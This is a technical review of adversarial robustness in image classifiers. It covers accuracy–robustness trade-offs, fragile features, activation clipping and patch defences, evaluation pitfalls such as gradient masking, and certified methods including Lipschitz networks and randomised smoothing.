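Suppose an attacker can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06. Moving all the weak features against the label shifts the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the average then has the correct sign only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack, about 5 points below the best accuracy on clean inputs.

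Combining the two kinds of feature does not solve the problem. Among 1,000 clean inputs, the strong feature is wrong on about 50, and only the weak features can reveal these exceptions. After an attack, the other 950 inputs look exactly like exceptions from the opposite class. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 errors, so it must trust the weak features on at least 40 of the 50 exceptions. It then mislabels at least the same proportion, 80%, of the 950 attacked inputs. In general,

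robust accuracy ≤ 19 × (1 − clean accuracy)

which gives at most 19% for this classifier. More training data cannot help, because the conflict is part of the task.

The proof shows that such tasks exist, but not that image classification is one of them. Tsipras and colleagues found that MNIST somewhat resembles these tasks. An ordinary linear classifier trained on it gave weight even to features only weakly correlated with the label, while a robust one did not.

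### Fragile features in real images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary networks rely on predictive but fragile patterns, which they call non-robust features. They call a feature f useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. In the constructed task, the attack lowers this average from 0.03 to −0.03 for a weak feature and from 0.90 to 0.84 for the strong one, so only the strong feature is robustly useful.

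To test whether real images contain useful non-robust features, they ran an experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and find a small change that makes the network predict that class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person, the label looks wrong, because a picture of a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

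With random target classes, the new network was 63.3% accurate, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on ordinary data and 10% for guessing. In another version, all images of a class had the same target. If every dog were labeled "cat", a network that learned from the dogs' visible shape would classify real dogs as cats and score close to zero. The network trained on this version scored 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

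Small changes to an input can therefore carry real information about its class. The experiment does not measure how much of an ordinary network's accuracy depends on that information, and it does not rule out replacing that information with robust features. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar tasks in which ordinary training produces a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

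Fragile features can also mislead a network. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at 4/255, using 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 15.9% of them and the robust one alone on 3.6%, so their accuracies differed by 12.3 points. In a related comparison, filtering out fine detail corrected the ordinary network on 31.8% of the images that only the robust one had labelled correctly. However, any two networks disagree on some images, so fragile features need not explain the whole 3.6%. Preprocessing does not easily fix the problem. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group that only the robust network labelled correctly, but others replaced them.

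Not every attack uses a predictive feature. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting weights, reasoning that a change to a real feature of the data should affect the copies too. At 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks on the original network hardly affected the copies, but at 8/255 only 0.2% did. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, reduced the share at 3/255 from 40% to 16%. Earlier work found that this method gives some robustness to small changes without lowering clean accuracy. But it did not make the predictive features harder to change. On average, an attacker still needed a change of only about 3/255, compared with 13/255 after adversarial training. Defenders may therefore be able to remove the weaknesses specific to one network with little loss of accuracy,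 but this does little against attacks at 8/255.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial inputs to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere. A toy experiment in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) illustrates how adversarial training could discard fragile features. It trained small networks to reconstruct 100 features from 20 neurons. When 70 of the features were weak, adversarial training dropped exactly those 70, even in settings where ordinary training kept all 100. However, the weak features were 30 times smaller than the others, so an attack could easily overwhelm them, and the networks were not classifiers. The result makes the mechanism plausible but does not show how much it matters in an image classifier.

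### Whether a classifier could be both accurate and robust

If images of different classes were too close together for the perturbation budget, no classifier could label all of them robustly. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances in the l-infinity norm for datasets including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. They excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images.

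| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Perturbation budget | Distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

In every dataset, the classes are more than twice the budget apart, and test images are slightly further than that from training images of other classes. Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are more than twice the budget apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible image of each class and chooses the closest class. If the CIFAR-10 distances hold for all possible images, an attacked image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. The proof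 does not apply to the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, because its classes overlap.

But a defender cannot build this classifier without knowing every possible image of each class. Built from only the training images, it is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is much less accurate than a neural network on photographs. The distances are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the l-infinity distance counts only the pixel value that differs most, and almost any two photographs differ a lot in at least one pixel.

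Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, training may fail to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a constructed family of two-class tasks. Every task in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple algorithm can learn to label clean inputs perfectly. But whatever learning algorithm is used, the classifiers it produces have an average robust accuracy below 51% across the family, barely better than guessing. Like the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, this result does not establish whether real images behave the same way.

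Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the main difficulty is generalising to new images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones, so it was large enough to fit both. On test images, it correctly labelled 83.5% of clean images and 43.5% of attacked ones.

Adding dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, narrowed this gap. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout had 96.66% clean accuracy, less than 3 points higher than the TRADES network. On CIFAR-10, however, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES by only 0.9 points, to 86.43%, more than 7 points below an ordinary network.

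### How much more data helps

Training on extra, correctly labelled examples can make a model less accurate when there is too little data. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show this for linear models that use the smallest weights that fit the data. Suppose the correct answer is always the value of feature a, and feature b is irrelevant. Before training, both features have a weight of zero. After training on one example in which a = 1, b = 1 and the answer is 1, the smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5, so the model's output now depends partly on b.

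If the features are independent with mean zero, and their variances are 1 for a and 9 for b, the average squared error rises from 1 to

0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 9 = 2.5

Adding a further example with a = 1, b = 0 and the answer 1 would correct the weights to 1 and 0 and remove the error. Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples, in the form of altered images. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that fitting these images can distort predictions elsewhere in a similar way.

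To test whether more data helps, researchers used an ordinary network to label 500,000 extra photographs, then ran adversarial training on the enlarged CIFAR-10 set. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with attacks at 8/255.

| Training method | Clean, original data | Clean, with extra images | Attacked, original data | Attacked, with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
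| Basic adversarial training | 87.3 | 91.8 | 45.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 63.1 |

The extra photographs improved both clean and robust accuracy. They also improved the ordinary network, so the fair comparison is between networks trained on the same images. Measured this way, the accuracy loss from basic adversarial training fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points and the loss from TRADES fell from 11.2 to 6.7, a reduction of about two-fifths in both cases. These results do not show whether more data would remove the rest.

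Evidence is mixed on how dataset size affects the loss of clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the number of labelled images grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could help clean accuracy when data was scarce, especially on MNIST, but lowered it once the training set was large enough. These patterns could both be part of the same curve, since Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues (2020) in which, for small perturbations, the gap first grows with more data and then disappears.

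The loss of accuracy also depends on how the attacker changes the image. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist rotations and shifts, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under attack rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. A slightly rotated photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so training on such images may help a network recognise new photographs.

### Permitted changes that mislead people

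Increasing both network size and data improves robustness further, but apparently not without limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from the size of the network and dataset. One has the form

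loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms approach zero and only E remains. Bartoldson and colleagues also adjusted B and E for the quality of the synthetic images. With perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts that accuracy under attacks at 8/255 will level off near 90%.

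Their best network, trained on 500 million mostly synthetic samples, reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Both figures are much higher than those of the networks trained only on CIFAR-10, so some of the accuracy loss at ordinary scale is avoidable. But training this network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and the scaling laws suggest that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰.

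To investigate the predicted limit, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the best network. They classed 727 as invalid because too few raters could recognise the original class. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like a clear picture of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Assuming people would correctly label every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

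A permitted change can turn a photograph of a horse into something that people no longer see as a horse. This complicates the argument from class separation, because Yang and colleagues measured distances between existing photographs. A classifier that still answers "horse" counts as robust, although the answer no longer matches the image. Training a classifier to give that answer could reduce clean accuracy. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks used in training can also produce such images, but they did not measure the effect on clean accuracy.

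The agreement between the human score and the scaling law is suggestive, but the law extrapolates far beyond the networks it was fitted to, and the human study had only three participants, all from the research team. CIFAR-10 images are also tiny, so the proportion of misleading images may differ at higher resolutions. Defenders have reason to check whether people can still recognise images altered at the chosen budget. If people often cannot, a smaller budget is more reasonable and should reduce accuracy less, as it did in Hou and Liu's tests.

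## Limiting activations against adversarial inputs

Clipping can repair a backdoored network because many triggers push a few activations far above their normal range. Adversarial patches, in which the attacker redraws a small part of the image, often do the same, but other adversarial inputs need not. Limiting activations is therefore most useful against patches. For attacks that change every pixel slightly, researchers have tried blocking small variations or rescaling channels, but much of the robustness they measured disappeared under stronger attacks.

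### Why a cap stops a spike but not many small changes

A bounded ReLU adds an upper limit t to the usual function:

bounded ReLU(z) = min(t, max(0, z))

Suppose a logit is the sum of 100 activations, each capped at 6 and multiplied by a weight of 0.1. On a clean image, every activation is 1.

| What the attack does | Rise in the logit without a cap | Rise with a cap of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Raises one activation from 1 to 60 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
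| Raises all 100 activations from 1 to 1.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Capping activations removes most of a large spike but has no effect on an attack that spreads small changes over many neurons. Clipping can miss a backdoor trigger for the same reason. Below the cap, a bounded ReLU has the same slope as an ordinary ReLU, so small changes pass through at full size. Projected gradient descent (PGD) can easily produce such spread-out changes because it adjusts every pixel value at once.

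*Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) proposed combining the bounded ReLU, which caps activations, with training on images with added random noise. The cap was meant to stop errors from growing as they pass from layer to layer, and the combination did better than an ordinary network against the attacks of the time. Later that year, Carlini and Wagner designed an attack that defeated this defence with input changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

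### Patches produce the extreme values that clipping can remove

A patch attack can change the pixels in a small region by any amount but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. It is limited by the patch's area, not by an l-infinity or l2 budget. On a 224 × 224 image, a patch covering 2% of the area is about 32 × 32 pixels.

Deep in a convolutional network, each position has a feature vector that lists the activations of all the channels there. Many networks average these vectors over all positions before calculating the logits. If there are 49 positions and each vector has a norm of 10, the average has a norm of at most 10. A patch that produces a vector with a norm of 1,000 at one position adds a vector with a norm of about 20 to the average, enough to outweigh all the other positions combined.

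*Defending Against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (ICCV 2021) found that patches designed to work on any image usually produce very long vectors, and it proposes shortening them. The simplest such rule shrinks any vector longer than a maximum C to length C, as DP-SGD does with gradients. With C = 10, the patched position in the example can contribute a length of at most 0.2 to the average. The paper's method has no weights to train and adds little computation. The paper describes the remaining accuracy on clean images as satisfactory, but it gives no proof that a patch cannot succeed.

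Shortening the vectors doesn't limit how many of them a patch can affect. In an ordinary deep network, each late feature depends on a large part of the image, so one patch can alter most of the features while keeping each at a normal length. *PatchGuard* (2020) avoids this with a network whose features each depend on only a small square of the image, called the receptive field. If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field is r pixels wide and neighbouring fields start s pixels apart, the patch can affect at most

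(p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

features in each direction. For a 32-pixel patch, 17-pixel fields and a spacing of 8, that is 6 in each direction, or 36 features out of 676.

In PatchGuard, each feature provides a separate amount of evidence for every class. The defence then has three steps:

1. Set any negative evidence to zero, so that a patch cannot count heavily against the true class.
2. For each class, find the window of features with the most evidence for it, and remove that window. The window is large enough to cover everything a patch could affect.
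3. Add up the remaining evidence, and choose the class with the highest total.

Suppose every clean feature gives 0.2 to "dog" and 0.05 to "cat", and a patch makes 36 features give 10 each to "cat" and nothing to "dog". Without masking, "cat" wins by 392 to 128. Masking removes 360 from "cat" and 7.2 from "dog", so "dog" wins by 120.8 to 32. The defender knows the maximum number of features a patch of a given size can affect, and can therefore prove for some images that no patch of that size will change the label.

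The loss in accuracy is large on difficult datasets. On ImageNet, PatchGuard's clean accuracy was about 55%, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. It could guarantee the correct label against a 2% patch on only about 26% of images. On an easier ten-class subset, clean accuracy was about 95% and the guarantee covered about 87% of images. Most of the loss on ImageNet comes from the small receptive fields, because a network limited to 17-pixel squares cannot recognise an object's overall shape. Masking lowers accuracy by about 2 more points, because it also removes real evidence when an object's most distinctive part fits inside the window. *PatchCleanser* (2021) avoided most of the loss by masking the image itself, which works with ordinary networks.

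### Keeping only the largest activations

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020) replaced ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2 and activations of 5.0, 3.1, 3.0 and 1.0, the rule keeps the first two. If an attacker raises the third activation by just 0.2, to 3.2, its output jumps from 0 to 3.2 and the second's drops from 3.1 to 0.

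A gradient describes only what happens while the set of winners stays the same. In the example, the gradient with respect to the third activation is zero at the starting point, even though raising that activation slightly would make the output jump. Jumps like this occur throughout a deep network, so standard PGD made little progress. The network appeared robust only because the defence hid the direction in which the attacker needed to move.

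In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated the gradient from the network's outputs at many random points near the image, which averages out the jumps in those outputs. Their attack followed this estimate and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to almost zero at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

### MeanSparse: blocking small variations

MeanSparse, a method from 2024, targets the small changes that a cap lets through. It takes a network that has already had adversarial training and adds an operator to its activation functions, without retraining. For a channel with mean μ and standard deviation σ on the training images, the operator turns an activation a into

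- μ, if |a − μ| ≤ ασ
- a, otherwise

where α sets the width of the blocked range. Suppose μ is 1.0, σ is 0.5 and α is 0.2, so the operator replaces everything between 0.9 and 1.1 with 1.0. An attack that moves the activation from 1.00 to 1.09 then has no effect. Variations this close to the mean contribute little to accuracy on clean images, so blocking them should cost the network little. However, a change that crosses the edge of the range becomes larger. Moving from 1.09 to 1.11 changes the output from 1.00 to 1.11, more than five times the original change.

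The gradient is zero within the blocked range, so a standard attack gets no information about how to push a blocked activation out of it. K-winners-take-all creates the same problem for testing. One solution is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network forwards but calculates the gradient as if the operator were absent.

RobustBench, a public ranking, gives results for MeanSparse on CIFAR-10 with and without BPDA. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. With BPDA added to two versions of PGD, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, lower than for the same network without MeanSparse. The CIFAR-100 results show the same reversal.

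| Dataset and network | Original network | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, lowest published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

The ImageNet row probably has the same explanation. The developers of MeanSparse reported 62.12% for the Swin-L, an image transformer. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists the same model at 58.92% and describes this as RobustBench's standard AutoAttack result. But RobustBench also collects results from attacks adapted to a particular defence, to find the lowest accuracy under any attack. On both CIFAR datasets, BPDA produced that lower figure. The 58.92% is therefore most likely the BPDA result, mislabelled as AutoAttack, although no source here confirms this.

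MeanSparse has almost no effect on clean accuracy, which fell from 93.68% to 93.60% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.22% to 75.13% on CIFAR-100. But if we use the lower robustness figures, it provides no measurable gain on any of the three datasets. A defender should compare models on their lowest robustness figures, especially when a defence contains an operator with a zero gradient.

### A3: rescaling channels

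Activation Amplification and Attenuation (A3) multiplies each channel by a number between 0 and 1 instead of cutting anything off. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, wanted to avoid the hidden gradients of k-winners-take-all, so they designed a module that changes smoothly with its input. It sits after a late block of layers and works in four steps:

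1. Average each channel over the image, and pass the averages through a small learned layer. The result is a mask, with a value near 1 for some channels and near 0 for the others.
2. Add up the sizes of all the activations to get s₁, and of those in the masked channels to get s₂.
3. Calculate f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁), which is always between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply the masked channels by 1 − f and the others by f.

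If s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 100, then f is about 0.67, and the module shrinks the masked channels to 33% of their size and the others to 67%. The scaling depends on the image because f does.

During training, A3 also makes an amplified copy of the activations by multiplying the masked channels by 1 + f and the others by 2 − f. One added loss term penalises the network if its cross-entropy loss on an attacked image is higher with attenuation than with amplification. Another pulls the attenuated logits for the clean and attacked images together and pushes them away from the amplified ones. At test time, the network uses only attenuation. The module adds 0.27 million weights to the 11.17 million in a ResNet-18 and increases its computation by less than 1%.

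Gonçalves and colleagues tested A3 with basic adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They also switched off the scaling at test time in a network trained with the module, which separates the effect of the training from that of the scaling. The C&W attack optimizes the gap between logits instead of the cross-entropy loss. All figures are accuracies in per cent, with attacks at 8/255.

| Test | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Trained with A3, scaling off | Trained with A3, scaling on |
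|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.04 | 85.11 | 84.37 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12 | 51.56 | 58.66 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51 | 48.87 | 57.01 |
| C&W, 30 steps | 48.19 | 51.62 | 52.33 |
| AutoAttack | 44.28 | 46.72 | 47.28 |

A3 raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. Training with the module accounts for 2.4 points of each gain. Turning on the scaling added the other 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, and caused all of the loss in clean accuracy. Most of the gain under PGD therefore comes from PGD failing to find input changes that would still fool the classifier.

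Running PGD for longer hardly helps the attacker, since accuracy was still 57.01% after 100 steps. C&W reduced it to 52.33% in 30 steps, even though the two attacks were almost equally effective against the ordinary network when PGD ran for 20 steps. This suggests that the scaling makes cross-entropy a poor objective for the attacker, although the experiments did not test that directly.

Variants of A3 fit the same pattern, with the details of the scaling affecting accuracy much more under PGD than under AutoAttack. Replacing the smooth mask with one that switches abruptly between 0 and 1 lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 58.66% to 52.23%, but under AutoAttack only from 47.28% to 46.83%. Replacing the logarithms with the ratio s₂/s₁ gave 51.95% under PGD and 46.85% under AutoAttack.

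Gonçalves and colleagues made three checks for hidden gradients. Accuracy fell when the attack used more steps, it fell when the attack had a larger budget, and an attack that only queries the network was less successful than attacks that use its gradients. These results make a complete failure like that of k-winners-take-all less likely, but they do not rule out a smaller one, because PGD can still miss many input changes that would fool the network even when all three checks pass. No published attack was designed for A3. A simple one would calculate the input change with the scaling off and then apply it to the network with the scaling on.

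Two older modules, CAS and CIFS, suppress the channels that seem most vulnerable. The same experiments show that PGD can be a misleading test of them. Under 20-step PGD, CAS reached 50.02% accuracy and CIFS 51.30%, both higher than the ordinary network. Under AutoAttack, they fell below the ordinary network, at 43.40% and 43.65%. They also lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 and 4.4 points.

A3 added 3.0 points under AutoAttack, more than the newer training objectives did, but its baseline was weak. Wang and Liu's ResNet-18 with basic adversarial training scored 46.74%, only half a point below A3, although A3 had higher clean accuracy. On a WideResNet-34-10, A3 added 3.4 points under AutoAttack and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, it added 3.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, it added 2.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3.

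The best position for the module depends on the network. In the ResNet-18, placing A3 after the first block instead of the fourth raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 47.02% without reducing clean accuracy, which was 85.27%. In the WideResNet, placing it after the first block reduced clean accuracy from 87.57% to 77.46% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.18% to 42.55%. Using two modules in the ResNet-18, after the third and fourth blocks, lowered clean accuracy to 71.13%. A defender who adds A3 to a different network therefore has to test several positions.

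### The curvature of the activation function

The shape of an activation function can also affect robustness, even when the function doesn't limit activations. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Smooth alternatives spread this change over a range of inputs, and their largest second derivative measures how abruptly the slope changes. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) compared three families of smooth functions, two of them in common use, in which a parameter α controls how sharply each function bends.

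| Function | Formula | Largest second derivative | Values of α that give 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | ln(1 + e^(αx)) / α | α/4 | 16 to 40 |
| Swish | x / (1 + e^(−αx)) | α/2 | 8 to 20 |

The experiments used adversarial training with perturbations of up to 8/255, varied the activation parameter α from 1 to 50, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack. The same α gave different results for different activation functions. When accuracy was plotted against each function's largest second derivative instead, the curves almost coincided for derivatives below 15. Robust accuracy was highest when the largest second derivative was between about 4 and 10. For standard Swish (α = 1), it is only 0.5.

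Yu and colleagues explain the peak as a compromise between too little and too much curvature. With too little, the function is close to a straight line over the range that matters, and the network cannot represent complicated boundaries between classes. Too much makes the training loss more sensitive to small changes in the weights, which earlier work links to worse performance on new attacked images. The sensitivity they measured was lowest in the same range of 4 to 10. They trained only one network for each setting, so small differences between neighbouring values could be chance. The peak itself is harder to attribute to chance, because it appeared in the same range for two networks, three training methods and both CIFAR datasets.

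On this explanation, curvature matters because it helps training find better weights, not because it blocks anything at test time. A3 is similar, since most of its gain under AutoAttack remained when the scaling was off.

An earlier activation function combines a smooth bend with a cap. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, define it as

ln(1 + e^(−αx)) / α + x, with x first clipped to between −γ/α and γ/α

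Apart from the clipping, this function is softplus written another way. With γ fixed at about 66.7, the best result came from α = 36, where a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 reached 51.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.82% for ReLU. At that setting, the function's largest second derivative is 9, within the range that worked best in the 2026 experiments. The function clips inputs beyond ±1.85, which would be about 6% of a layer's inputs if they followed a standard normal distribution.

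The gain of 2.1 points is not clear evidence for capping activations, because γ was fixed and every increase in α both sharpened the bend and lowered the cap. The bend alone could explain the improvement. Training with α = 36 and no clipping would show whether the cap helps. The comparison also somewhat favours the new function, because its figure is the best from many values of α, while the ReLU figure is the best of three runs with one setting. Clean accuracy is reported only for networks without adversarial training, where the best setting reached 96.50% and ReLU 95.98%, so the effect on clean accuracy in a robust network is unknown.

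## Proving a limit on what an altered input can do

Accuracy measured by running attacks can fall when someone runs a better attack, as happened with MeanSparse. A proof covers every change within a stated limit, so a better attack within that limit cannot lower the accuracy it guarantees. PatchGuard provides such a proof for patches. For small changes anywhere in the image, the two main methods are to build a network whose output can only change slowly as the input changes, and to take a vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the image. Both give guarantees mainly for l2 changes, and both lower clean accuracy.

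A defender could also keep an ordinary network and have a solver search for an altered input that fools it. However, Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that getting an exact answer for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so the search can become impractically slow as the network grows.

### How a margin becomes a certified radius

A network's Lipschitz constant L limits how fast its logits can change. If F(x) is the list of logits for an image x, then for any two images

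‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖₂

Unlike clipping, a small L also limits the effect of small changes spread over many neurons.

If a defender knows L, no l2 change smaller than this radius can change the label:

radius = margin / (√2 × L)

Moving the logits by a distance r narrows the margin between the top two by at most √2 × r. The worst case lowers the top logit by r/√2 and raises the runner-up by r/√2.

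For example, if a network with L = 1 gives "bird" a logit of 3.0 and its closest rival 2.5, the margin is 0.5 and the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. A change of exactly that size could at worst bring both logits to 2.75, and any smaller change leaves "bird" ahead. The calculation needs only the network's logits, so it takes a single pass.

The guarantee is only that the label stays the same within the certified radius, so a wrong label can be certified too. For example, a network could classify a picture of a dog as "bird" with a certified radius of 0.35.

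### Why orthogonal weights keep the bound tight

If one layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most six. The Lipschitz constant of a network is therefore no larger than the product of its layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector, and the constant for ReLU is 1.

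This product is usually far too high, because one layer may shrink a change that the previous layer stretched. Suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 2 and its second by 0.5, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. For ten such pairs in a row, the product is about a million, so the certified radius is about a million times too small.

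Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they only rotate or reflect vectors, which preserves their length, so a chain of them has a Lipschitz constant L of exactly 1. An ordinary network can double its margins by doubling the weights of its last layer, but this also doubles L and leaves the radius unchanged. Fixing L at 1 rules this out, so any increase in the margin also increases the radius.

Defenders can also limit the singular values of ordinary layers. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, presents a fast way to do this, but finds that adversarial inputs transfer more easily between the resulting smoother models, which is a drawback for a defender who combines several models in a vote. *Orthogonium* (2026) collects many published designs for layers with a known constant in one software library.

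### LipNeXt

Until recently, networks of this kind were small and did poorly on ImageNet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them up to two billion weights. Each block of their network works in five steps:

1. Add a learned number at each position in the image, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a quarter of the channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.
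4. Multiply by the transpose of R, which undoes the mixing from R, then by another orthogonal matrix, and add a bias.
5. Take the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels and leave the rest unchanged.

The shifts replace the usual convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the channel and perhaps flip its sign. Within the blocks, only the shifts move information between positions, and removing them lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. The absolute value replaces ReLU, which would erase any change that stays below zero.

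To keep its matrices orthogonal during training, LipNeXt updates each one by multiplying it by a small rotation. An ordinary training step would make them slightly non-orthogonal. LipNeXt approximates the rotation with a few matrix multiplications, and once per epoch replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

The table gives, in per cent, clean accuracy and certified accuracy at three l2 radii. A radius of 36/255, or 0.14, allows one value to change by 36 steps, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image to change by about two-thirds of a step each.

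| Training data | Weights | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 and synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 and synthetic images | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |

The best CIFAR-10 network is only 2 or 3 percentage points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network trained without synthetic images, although training on them would probably improve the ordinary network too. Without synthetic images, increasing the network's size from 64 million to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting.

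The loss is much larger on ImageNet. The two-billion-weight LipNeXt network trained for a radius of 36/255 had 57.0% clean accuracy, about 19 points below an ordinary ResNet-50, and 41.2% certified accuracy. BRONet, a 2025 network with 86 million weights that also used synthetic images, had clean accuracy 4.7 points lower than LipNeXt's, but its certified accuracy was only half a point lower. Training LipNeXt for a radius of 1 gave 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with a previous best certified accuracy of 14.2% at that radius. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening the network kept raising both clean and certified accuracy, so larger versions may do better.

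### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including image transformers, whose attention layers have no simple Lipschitz bound. It classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest l2 radius that such a vote can guarantee from the label probabilities alone. The procedure has four steps, shown here with the CIFAR-10 settings from *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026):

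1. Make 100 copies of the image, adding noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and find their most common label.
2. Classify 10,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the label's true probability under noise. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a bound that is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If p is below one half, abstain. Otherwise, return the label with the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

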